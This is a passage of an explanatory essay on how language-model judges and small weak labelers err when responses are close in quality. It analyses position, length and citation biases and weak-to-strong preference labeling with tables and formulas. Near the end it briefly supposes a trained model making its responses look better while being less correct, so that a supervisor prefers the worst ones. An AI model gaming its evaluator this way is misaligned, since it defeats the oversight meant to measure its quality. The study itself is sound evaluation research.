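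The figures also leave out ties, including every case where GPT-4 changed its answer when the two responses swapped places. This removed roughly a third of the votes, probably from the closest comparisons. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language-model judges call more ties as gaps narrow when they judge the relevance of search results. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the human voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and in about a third of cases the voters were willing to switch, so they evidently did not hold many of these choices strongly.

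Human annotators also agree more when the quality gap is larger. In Meta's final evaluation of Llama 2, three annotators rated each comparison with a rival model on a seven-point scale. Touvron and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found values from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was low when the models were evenly matched, as with the largest Llama 2 and ChatGPT, where Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. It was higher when one model was clearly better, as when a mid-sized Llama 2 beat Falcon more than 75% of the time.

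### Gaps rated by other people

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured the gap in each pair without relying on the judge, by using texts that people had already rated. The texts were 200 reading passages that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand, and 200 student essays that graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six small language models judged the texts in pairs and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same text both times, for roughly the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings and the quarter with the largest. The essays in the smallest-gap group had identical scores.

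| Judge | Passages, closest | Passages, widest | Essays, closest | Essays, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every judge was more consistent on wide gaps, and this time the judge's own confidence can't explain the trend. A judge that always preferred the worse text would score 100%, so consistency doesn't measure accuracy. Rates can fall below 50% because a judge that always picks the text it reads first changes its choice whenever the order is swapped. Gemma 3 4B came close to always picking the first text on the passages closest in quality, and order still decided more than half of its choices on the widest gaps.

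Gemma 3 4B's choices were still useful when combined. Brocai and Becker counted a choice as a tie if it changed with the order of the passages, then ranked the passages from the results. This ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was far more consistent. Gemma 3 4B's remaining choices must usually have been right, and the ranking combined many of them for each passage.

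Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps correlated strongly with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). This fits the logistic curve, under which a wrong choice on a close pair is almost as probable as a right one and so is little evidence about the judge. A wrong choice on a wide pair is strong evidence of a problem.

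Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched human choices on 60% of pairs and differed only in where they disagreed. The judges that disagreed mostly on pairs with wide quality gaps produced much worse rankings. A single agreement figure can't distinguish these judges from the better ones, and it depends heavily on close pairs, where disagreement is most common.

This supports the view that errors on close pairs do little harm, at least when they are random. A judge that always favored the longer of two similar texts, by contrast, would keep pushing long texts up the ranking.

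### Gaps measured in the laboratory

Human ratings are opinions, but some tasks have answers that researchers can measure. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, which of two molecules had the higher value for solubility, binding to a dopamine receptor or inhibition of a liver enzyme. Laboratory results supplied both the right answer and the gap, which the researchers expressed in standard deviations of each property.

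Claude's accuracy was close to chance on molecules with similar values. It generally rose with the gap, but reached only about 65% on the widest gaps. The safety model had nearly the same accuracy on "significantly better" helpfulness pairs, although no labeler's opinion could have raised or lowered Claude's figure.

Claude might do better on molecules drawn at random. The pairs appear to come from simulated drug searches, in which cheaper methods compared the molecules first and forwarded the pairs whose order they were least sure of. Such pairs could be unusually hard at any given gap. But a developer would probably use an expensive judge in much the same way, so the result may be a fair indication of how well such a judge would do in practice.

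In most of their experiments, Wijaya and colleagues replaced the expert judge with a simulated one that was right 75% of the time regardless of the gap. Claude's pooled accuracy was below 75% even on the widest gaps, and the search found the best molecules more slowly when it used Claude's judgments.

If the molecules in the widest-gap pairs differ by two standard deviations, Claude's choices lose an average of 0.7 standard deviations per comparison. That is seven times the 0.1 that guessing would lose at a gap of 0.2.

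## What a 125-million-parameter labeler gets wrong

An experiment with a very small labeler gives some direct support to the hypothesis that weak supervisors err mainly when two responses are close in quality. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained larger models on labels from OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, and these models did about as well as models trained on human labels. Tao and Li concluded that OPT-125M errs mainly when the responses differ subtly and stays reliable when the difference is clear. Their data show that its mistakes harmed the larger models much less than random mistakes would have, but the published averages can't show how its error rate changes with the quality gap.

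### How the small model labels a pair

The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. After filtering by length, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs. They kept the human labels on one part of the data and hid them on the rest.

OPT-125M learned from the labeled part in two steps. It first learned to imitate the responses that people had preferred, and Tao and Li saved a copy of the model at that point. They then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. To label a new pair, they calculated how far DPO had moved the model's probability of writing each response:

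score = log(probability after DPO / probability in the saved copy)

The response with the higher score was labeled "chosen." For example, if DPO had doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B, A was labeled "chosen."

Tao and Li then trained larger models, the "students", with the same two steps on the rest of the data, using OPT-125M's labels in place of the human ones. For comparison, they trained identical students on the same pairs with the original human labels. They judged each student mainly by the average gold reward of its responses to test prompts, computed by a reward model built on Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

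### The students' results

The first version of the paper gives average gold rewards for two students and three small labelers:

| Source of labels | OPT-1.3B as student | Mistral-7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

OPT-125M's labels also matched or beat human labels when the students were OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters, and when Tao and Li used two other gold reward models. Even when only a sixteenth of the data had human labels for OPT-125M to learn from, its student came close to the one trained on human labels.

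The small model's lead over human labels may be chance. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, and the averages were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels. They report variances of 0.12 and 0.14 across the runs, so the standard error of the 0.14 difference would be about 0.23. GPT-4 also compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on human labels, using 100 prompts and five different student models, and preferred each about half the time. It is therefore safer to describe the small model's labels as about as good as human labels than as better.

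Larger labelers brought little improvement. Students performed about equally well whether their labels came from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B or Llama-3-8B, which is over sixty times the size of OPT-125M. GPT-4's labels produced a worse student than OPT-125M's, but GPT-4 was given only written instructions, while the other labelers were trained on the crowd workers' choices.

Tao and Li also tested summaries of Reddit posts, where weak labels beat human ones for all four sizes of OPT student, but a later study found the opposite. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained students of the same four sizes as a baseline for their method, which gives more weight to labels the small model is confident in. They measured how often a gold reward model scored the student's response above one from before its preference training. On the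 Reddit summaries, human labels won at every size, averaging 55.2% against 50.0% for weak labels. On HH-RLHF, weak labels were slightly ahead, at 61.2% against 59.9%. Each of these results comes from a single training run with different settings from Tao and Li's, so the disagreement doesn't show which study is right about summaries.

### What the disagreements cost

To explain why the weak labels worked so well, Tao and Li compared them with the hidden human labels. The labels matched on 60.6% of pairs. The table shows the average gold reward of the chosen and rejected responses. In the last two rows, "chosen" means chosen by OPT-125M.

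| Pairs | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, human labels | 5.77 | 4.23 | 1.52 |
| All pairs, weak labels | 5.63 | 4.39 | 1.23 |
| Weak and human labels match (60.6%) | 5.93 | 3.66 | 2.27 |
| Weak and human labels differ (39.4%) | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |

The average for all weak labels follows from the last two rows:

0.606 × 2.27 − 0.394 × 0.36 = 1.38 − 0.14 = 1.23 (after rounding)

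The same rows can be used to calculate the average difference for the human labels. Where the labels differ, humans chose the response that OPT-125M rejected, so the second term changes sign and the difference is 1.38 + 0.14 = 1.52. (The printed human averages, 5.77 and 4.23, differ by 1.54, but the other rows imply that 4.23 should be about 4.25.) Replacing the human labels with weak ones lowers the average difference by about 0.28, or less than a fifth, even though it changes almost 40% of the labels.

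Random mistakes would have lowered the average difference far more. Reversing a random 39.4% of the human labels would reduce it from 1.52 to 1.52 × (0.606 − 0.394), or about 0.32. Tao and Li trained a student on labels of this kind, and its gold reward was 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the student trained on OPT-125M's labels. The two sets match the human labels equally often, so the share of matching labels is a poor guide to how useful labels are.

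They also trained students on each part of the data separately:

| Training data | Weak labels | Human labels with random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match the human labels | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict the human labels | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Dropping the pairs whose labels contradicted people's choices helped a great deal when the labels had been reversed at random, but made almost no difference when they came from OPT-125M. Training only on randomly reversed labels lowered the student's score from its initial 2.22, while training only on the labels where OPT-125M disagreed with people raised it by 1.79.

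That last gain is surprising because on those pairs OPT-125M chose the response with the lower gold reward on average. Much of the gain probably came from the first training step, in which the student imitates the chosen responses. Those responses had an average gold reward of 5.17, so imitating them could raise a score of 2.22 even if they were the worse ones in their pairs.

### Whose mistakes they are

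Some of OPT-125M's disagreements with the crowd workers aren't errors. The gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements, and GPT-4 preferred that choice 46% of the time.

If we treat the gold reward as correct and ignore ties, OPT-125M was right and the human label wrong on 17.5% of all pairs, and the reverse was true on 21.9%. The small model was therefore only about 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the human labels. Its total error rate is higher than 21.9% because it also includes pairs that both labeled wrongly, and the share of those pairs isn't in the published figures.

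Some of the human labels are close to arbitrary. In one HH-RLHF pair that Afzali and colleagues print, both responses are "You're welcome", and the dataset still records one of them as preferred. Disagreements on such pairs provide no evidence about the labeler's accuracy, but they make its mistakes look concentrated on close pairs.

The gold reward model may have its own faults, though. Tao and Li print four disagreements between OPT-125M and human labelers with gold rewards, and OPT-125M's choice has the higher reward in all four. In two of these, people preferred a response that asked the user to clarify the question, and OPT-125M chose one that answered directly. For example, when a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, OPT-125M chose a list of vegetables (gold reward 6.82), while the crowd worker chose a response asking whether the user meant nutrients in particular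 (gold reward 3.25).

The list does look more useful. But if both models simply favor direct answers, the gold reward would agree with OPT-125M even when asking was the better response. Four examples, presumably picked to show the small model outdoing people, aren't enough to tell how common this is.

### Large gaps that cancel

Tao and Li's conclusion about subtle differences rests largely on the average of −0.36. Close pairs would produce an average near zero, but so would pairs with wide gaps if the small model was right on some and wrong on others. The vegetable pair has a gap of 3.57, wider than the average difference of 2.27 on pairs where the labels match.

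The published figures allow a wide range of possibilities. OPT-125M's choice had the higher gold reward in 44.3% of disagreements and the lower one in 55.7%, and the average difference was −0.36. Each row below is consistent with all of these numbers:

| Average size of the gap on all disagreements | Where OPT-125M was right | Where the human label was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
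| 2 | 1.85 | 2.12 |
| 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the first row, the disagreements are as subtle as Tao and Li suggest, but in that case the gaps on which OPT-125M erred were about three times as wide as those on which people erred. In the last row, the gap on a typical disagreement is wider than the average gap on matching pairs. Training on the weak labels raised the OPT-1.3B student's average gold reward by 2.61, so a gap of 2 or 3 is not subtle.

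If the differences follow a bell curve with an average of −0.36, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.5 for 44.3% of them to be above zero. The average gap would then be about 2, as in the third row, and OPT-125M would have chosen a response more than 2 points worse in about a quarter of the disagreements. The real distribution may have a much sharper peak near zero, in which case the gaps would be smaller.

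The figures even fit a labeler whose accuracy doesn't depend on the gap. Suppose that OPT-125M is right on 69.5% of pairs and the human labels on 74%, whatever the gap, and that the average gap is 3.16. If their errors are almost independent, the labels match on about 60% of pairs. The average difference is 3.16 × (0.695 − 0.305) = 1.23 for the weak labels and 3.16 × (0.74 − 0.26) = 1.52 for the human labels, which are the values Tao and Li report. With a slight correlation between the errors, the other figures also fit.

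A labeler like this is unlikely, since the judges in the last section did better on wide gaps. But the gold-reward averages alone can't rule it out. They show that, when errors are weighted by the size of the gap, OPT-125M's labels are only slightly worse than people's. That could be because both sets of labels are good on wide gaps or mediocre everywhere.

### GPT-4's repeated verdicts

Tao and Li's best evidence for their conclusion comes from a separate test. They randomly sampled 100 examples from the matches and disagreements and asked GPT-4 ten times per pair which response was more helpful and less harmful. The response GPT-4 chose more often received an average of 84% of the ten verdicts on matches and 66% on disagreements.

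The lowest possible share is 0.5, but random verdicts would average 0.62, because ten coin flips usually split unevenly. GPT-4's verdicts on the disagreements were therefore only slightly more consistent than coin flips. On one of these pairs, about whether a snorkeler should wear a life jacket, its verdicts split five to five.

As a rough model, suppose GPT-4 guesses on unclear pairs and always gives the same answer on clear ones. The two averages then imply that 58% of the pairs where OPT-125M matched the human label were clear, but only 10% of the pairs where it disagreed. So OPT-125M contradicted the human label on about 10% of clear pairs, compared with 39.4% of pairs overall. The imaginary labeler with constant accuracy would do worse on clear pairs. It errs on 30.5% of pairs at every gap, so it would contradict even perfect human labels that often if its errors were independent of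 people's.

This supports Tao and Li, and noise in the human labels probably can't explain all of it. But the rough model also implies that OPT-125M contradicted people on 58% of unclear pairs, which is more often than random guessing would. Either the division into clear and unclear pairs is too simple or the small samples were unrepresentative, so the 10% figure could be very inaccurate.

GPT-4's consistency also measures only the differences that GPT-4 can detect, which may not be differences in quality. The test therefore suggests that OPT-125M's labels differed from people's mostly on pairs where GPT-4 detected little difference. It does not show that the responses in those pairs were about equally good.

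### Sorting the labels by gap

A more direct test would sort the pairs by the absolute gap in gold reward, ignoring which response the labeler chose. For each range of gaps, researchers would count how often OPT-125M picked the response with the higher gold reward. If Tao and Li are right, its accuracy should be near 50% on the narrowest gaps and approach 100% on the widest. The imaginary labeler with constant accuracy would stay at 69.5%. If OPT-125M's accuracy rose and then leveled off at, say, 85%, the model would still misjudge some pairs no matter how wide the gap.

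The same calculation for the human labels would show at which gaps the small model makes more errors than people do. Multiplying each error rate by its gap would show where the weak labels lose the most quality. Neither calculation would need new labels, because Tao and Li already had gold rewards for these pairs. It would help to sort the pairs with one gold reward model and check the labels with another. If one model did both, its random errors would make some close pairs look far apart, and the labeler would seem to fail on wide gaps.

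Afzali and colleagues compare labelers using averages over all pairs, but their results show how much a small model's agreement with human labels depends on how it is trained. OPT-125M matched the human labels on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs when they trained it with Tao and Li's two steps, but on 63.8% when they trained it as an ordinary reward model. Size mattered less. In a newer family of models, also trained as ordinary reward models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement across three datasets from 62.5% to 65.7%.

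The 52.1% is well below the 60.6% in the original experiment. This may be because the test, as Afzali and colleagues describe it, compares the raw probabilities of the two responses without dividing by those in the saved copy. Raw probabilities favor short responses, since each additional word lowers the probability of the whole text.

Their results also suggest that such a labeler is less useful when the responses differ from those it learned from. In the main experiments of both studies, the small model compared only responses already in the dataset, which were much like its training examples. Afzali and colleagues also had the student write new pairs during training for the small model to label. The students did much worse than when a dedicated reward model supplied the labels. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the new responses, which grew less and less like those the small model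 had learned to judge.

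## Biases that decide close comparisons

When two responses are close in quality, a judge may choose between them based on length, formatting, or which one came first. Unlike random errors, errors from these biases don't cancel out as a developer collects more labels.

### A bias term

The logistic model needs one more term to describe this. Let the gap be A's quality minus B's, so that it is negative when A is worse. Then

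P(choose A) = σ(β × gap + b),

where β is the judge's sensitivity to quality and b is the pull toward A from some other feature, such as coming first. Quality and bias balance when A is worse by exactly b/β. If A is worse by less than that, it usually wins anyway. With β = 1 and b = 1, a response that is worse by 0.5 wins 62% of the time.

The same bias misleads a less sensitive judge over a wider range of quality gaps. With b = 1, a judge with β = 2 usually prefers a worse response that the bias favors only if the gap is less than 0.5, but a judge with β = 0.5 does so for gaps up to 2. The table shows the accuracy of a judge with β = 1 and b = 1.

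| Gap | Better response has the favored feature | Worse response has it | Average of the two | Same judge without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% | 99% | 99.3% |

At small gaps, the bias barely changes average accuracy because it corrects almost as many labels as it makes wrong. But the labels it makes wrong are all on pairs where the worse response has the feature. At a gap of 0.5, a majority vote of 101 independent labels from the biased judge would be right less than 1% of the time on such a pair, compared with more than 99% for the unbiased judge. A model trained on the biased labels could learn to produce the feature instead of better responses.

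The bias also lowers quality beyond the closest pairs. When the worse response always has the favored feature, this judge's average loss of quality peaks at 0.57, at a gap of about 1.6. Without the bias, the peak would be 0.28.

### GPT-4 and the order of the answers

In an early test of position bias, Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score two chatbots' answers to 80 questions, then score them again in the opposite order (*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, 2023). They instructed GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 46.3% of the questions when the chatbots were Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when they were Vicuna-13B and the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

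GPT-4 favored the first answer when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT. Vicuna-13B won on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. This gap is better evidence of bias than the 46.3% rate at which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order was swapped, since a judge that flipped a coin every time would contradict itself on half the questions. Against Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B won on 92.5% of the questions in either position. ChatGPT as judge had a stronger bias, toward the second answer. It preferred Vicuna-13B's answers to its own on 2.5% of the questions when Vicuna-13B's came first and on 82.5% when they came second.

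Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the difference between the two answers' scores. GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the scores were within a point of each other, and was fairly stable when they were three or more points apart. The bias term predicts this pattern, but the scores were apparently GPT-4's own, so answers with similar scores may not be close in quality.

### Newer judges

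In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the quality gap without using the judge's scores. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 language models compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that the answers in the hard set were closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, including changes between a win and a tie.

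| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People (sample of 50 questions) | 15% | 33% |

All 13 models were less consistent on the hard set. The human figures aren't quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so those figures measure disagreement between people. The models' figures also reflect causes other than position bias. For example, a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs of answers. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%.

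Another cause is chance, since language models normally choose their words partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. The study was small and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the figure includes some position bias. The rate of differing verdicts was only about 5% on a typical pair, but over 20% on more than a quarter of the pairs. Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote of 11 runs would usually match the verdict of all 50, though the judge's usual choice may not be the better answer.

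*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias by showing 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and calculating how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4, from 2026, was off by 8.3 points, and GPT-4o, from 2024, by 4.5.

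The two most biased judges were also among the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so a developer who tested only repeatability would have thought them dependable.

These averages probably understate the bias on close pairs. If half of the pairs had gaps wide enough that order made no difference, Qwen 3 8B must have picked the first response on 88% of the rest. An average near zero doesn't rule out bias, since a judge could favor the first response on some kinds of question and the second on others.

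### How position bias hides sensitivity

Position bias can also make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. In *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this happens when a developer fits the ordinary logistic curve to the labels and ignores which response came first. Even if each response comes first half the time, the fitted sensitivity on close pairs is only about

β × (1 − D²),

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be 36% of the true value.

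This happens because such a judge's choice is already nearly settled, so quality can change it little. On the logistic curve, a small improvement in a response raises its chance of winning, *p*, by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.09, or 36% as large, when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1. The judge in the first table shows the same effect, since its average accuracy of 60% at a gap of 0.5 is what an unbiased judge with β = 0.79 would achieve.

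Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 language-model judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions, then fitted its sensitivity on another set with and without a position term. The ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − D². For example, Llama 4 Scout's fitted sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when they included the position term.

Averaging each judge's verdicts over both response orders did not fully correct for position bias. It left Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity at 54% of the position-adjusted value, though the figure for the median judge was 93%.

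A developer who drops the judges ranked least sensitive could therefore drop the wrong ones. Accounting for position changed which three judges ranked lowest on three of four datasets. It also replaced claude-v1 with GPT-4, the human voters' favorite, at the top of a chatbot ranking based on the judges' verdicts.

Because of the lost sensitivity, each biased label still carries less information about quality. Under the logistic model, a developer using the judge with D = 0.8 would need about three times as many labels to estimate a small gap as with an unbiased judge of the same sensitivity. The developer would need nearly eight times as many if they showed each pair once in a random order and did not record the order.

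Some judges show little sensitivity even after the adjustment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of the comparisons made in both orders, and its fitted sensitivity after the adjustment was still zero.

### Why swapping works for position but not for length

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers can measure position bias by having the judge compare the same two responses in both orders. In the notation used here, the log-odds of choosing A are β × gap + b when A comes first and β × gap − b when it comes second. Their average is β × gap, and half their difference is b. With only one order, log-odds of 1 could reflect A's higher quality, position bias, or both.

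A judge usually gives a choice rather than a probability, so the developer has to estimate b from many pairs, each judged in both orders. Averaging over both orders keeps either response from benefiting from its position, but the judge is still less sensitive than it would be without the bias.

Judging each pair in both orders may not raise accuracy much in practice. Wang and colleagues compared six GPT-4 judgments per question in one order with three in each order. Agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 60.9% to 62.5%, or about one question in 80. This small gain is consistent with the first table, where the bias lowers average accuracy on close pairs by only two to four percentage points.

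Swapping the order of two responses can't reveal a preference for length, because the longer response is longer in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each response has its own unknown quality, comparisons alone can't separate that quality from a preference for any fixed feature of the response. Suppose a judge picks an elaborate answer over a plain one 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. The elaborate answer might be better by 1 on the judge's scale, or the two might be equally good and the judge might have a bias of 1 toward elaboration. If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lower the bias by the same amount, the predicted choices don't change.

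More data doesn't help. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and still gained no information about the size of the preference.

A common correction adds length to the model as a variable and estimates its effect, assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues built sets of answers where this was true by adding empty elaboration to some answers, regardless of how many correct statements they contained. On these sets, the correction raised recovery of the five best answers from 50% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. But on a set of news summaries where people rated longer summaries higher, it lowered recovery from 52% to 43%, because it removed real differences in quality along with the bias.

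*OSCAR* can estimate a length effect despite the proof because it gives each chatbot a single quality score across all prompts, while the length of the chatbot's responses varies. This works only if a chatbot's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones.

A developer can measure a judge's bias toward elaborate responses by having it compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. If the extra text adds no value, the two versions are equal in quality, and any preference that remains after the developer corrects for the order of the responses is bias. In one such test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time. Someone still has to decide, for each kind of extra text, whether it adds value.

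A developer can also collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied the correction in 6,000 simulated decisions where length reflected real quality. But with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the decisions where length was misleading.

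The same ambiguity affects simple measures of length bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues defined the bias as favoring longer responses even when they are less clear or accurate. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the responses, found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that the bias is now small. But if the longer responses in their test were usually better, an unbiased judge would have shown a positive correlation.

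Their judges also included GPT-4o-mini, the model that always chose the elaborate version. Part of the explanation may be that it penalized obvious padding. It seems to have favored text that looked substantial, and word count is a poor measure of that.

### Setting style against substance

Another approach is to build pairs in which the worse response looks better. LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs with human-verified answers, includes several such sets. In one, the longer response was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 40%. Xu and colleagues used some of the correct answers to fit a correction for length and formatting, which raised the judge's accuracy on this set from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge did not favor longer responses too often, accuracy was 94% before the correction and 93% after.

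The improvement shows that superficial features had misled the judge, but not that the corrected judge can recognize quality. Always picking the shorter response would score about 87% on this set. A test in which style and substance conflict in every pair can reward a judge for the opposite bias, so it should be used together with ordinary pairs.

Citations can bias judges in a similar way to length. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and blocks of evidence to copies of answers without changing their substance. The judges could call a tie, which was the correct verdict, but GPT-5.5 preferred the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length alone did not account for the effect.

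When the answer with citations was plainly wrong and the other was right, the judges chose correctly in at least 93% of cases. So citations decided many comparisons between answers of equal quality but rarely led the judges to choose a plainly wrong one. That fits the bias term, at least for errors the judges could detect.

### When debiasing produces ties

A simple remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and to call a tie when the substance is the same. Allowing ties is useful in itself because forced choices hide them. Zhang and colleagues show that a 60–40 split between two responses could come from a judge that would never call a tie, or from one that would call a tie 80% of the time if allowed.

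Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts of increasing strictness. The stricter ones stopped the supervisor from choosing responses for their citations, but had a drawback on the 100 pairs with a moderate quality gap. In these pairs, both responses gave the right answer, but in the one with citations, a step in the supporting argument was missing or weakened. Two people independently preferred the complete response in 91 of the pairs.

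With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete response every time. When the prompt told the judges to put correctness first, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called nearly all the other comparisons ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 2%. Zhao and colleagues treat that prompt as a stress test that nobody should use in practice, but Claude's and DeepSeek's rates had already fallen under the correctness-first prompt.

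Many of the new ties did not reflect reasonable doubt. On pairs with a moderate gap, under the correctness-first prompt, human annotators called a tie on only about one in eight of the pairs that Claude called ties. On pairs with an even smaller gap, the annotators mostly called ties too, so the judges' ties there were probably appropriate.

The bias term could explain this. Suppose a stricter prompt leaves the bias b in place but makes the judge call a tie unless the total pull toward one response exceeds a threshold. To stop citations from deciding comparisons between equal responses, the threshold must be at least b. A better response without citations then has to overcome both the bias and the threshold, so it wins only if it leads by more than 2b/β, twice the lead it needed before. The real judges may work differently, but in the experiment ties did replace correct choices, and the worse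 response almost never won.

A developer could easily miss this loss, because the stricter prompts did well on equal pairs and on plainly wrong answers. If the developer then discarded ties, the training data would lose many of the pairs that contrast a complete argument with an incomplete one.

Splitting the judge's work into two steps avoided most of the loss. One call turned each response into a record of its answer, its supporting steps and anything missing, without the citations, and another call compared the records. The judges then chose the complete response in at least 96.5% of cases. This cost five to six times as much as a single call. The first call also did part of the judging, because it listed the missing steps.

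## Large differences that a weak supervisor cannot see

Citations rarely led the judges in the last section to prefer an answer that was plainly wrong. But an answer can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Suppose a supervisor compares two proofs of the same theorem, one clumsy but correct and the other well written but invalid because it divides by zero halfway through. The quality gap is about as large as it can be, yet a supervisor who misses the division will compare only the writing and pick the invalid proof.

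### Perceived and true quality

To describe this, we can split the quality gap into a part the supervisor can see, *v*, and a part it can't see, *h*, so that gap = *v* + *h*. The chance of a correct label then depends only on the visible part:

P(correct) = σ(β × *v*).

If the correct but clumsy proof is better by 6 in correctness and worse by 1 in clarity, the quality gap is 5, but *v*, the part the supervisor can see, is −1. A supervisor with sensitivity β = 2 picks that proof only 12% of the time. If the supervisor could see the whole gap, it would almost never be wrong.

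Clear writing is a real merit and the supervisor judges it correctly, so this differs from a bias toward length or position. If a developer corrected for the supervisor's preference for clarity, the supervisor would have to guess, because it still wouldn't see the division by zero.

The shape of the accuracy curve depends on how *v* changes as the true gap grows. The table shows some possibilities for β = 2.

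| What the supervisor sees | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gap | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Half of the gap | 73% | 95% | almost 100% |
| No difference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worse response looks better by 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Worse response looks better by a fifth of the gap | 40% | 23% | 2% |

A supervisor that sees half of every gap behaves like one with half the sensitivity, so it becomes reliable once the gap is large enough. If it sees no difference, it is right 50% of the time at every gap size. The last row could occur if a model improves a response's presentation at the expense of its correctness, so that the worst responses look best. When the worse response looks better, a more sensitive supervisor makes more errors. With β = 4, accuracy in the fourth row would fall from 27% to 12%.

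Real data probably mix these cases. Suppose that on 90% of pairs with a gap of 10 the supervisor sees the whole gap, and on the other 10% the worse response looks better by 0.5. Its average accuracy is 93%. Occasional careless mistakes could produce a similar ceiling, but a majority vote would remove them. Here, a majority vote of 101 independent labels per pair would lower accuracy to 90%, because it would pick the worse response on nearly all of the misleading pairs.

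### Right and wrong answers that look alike

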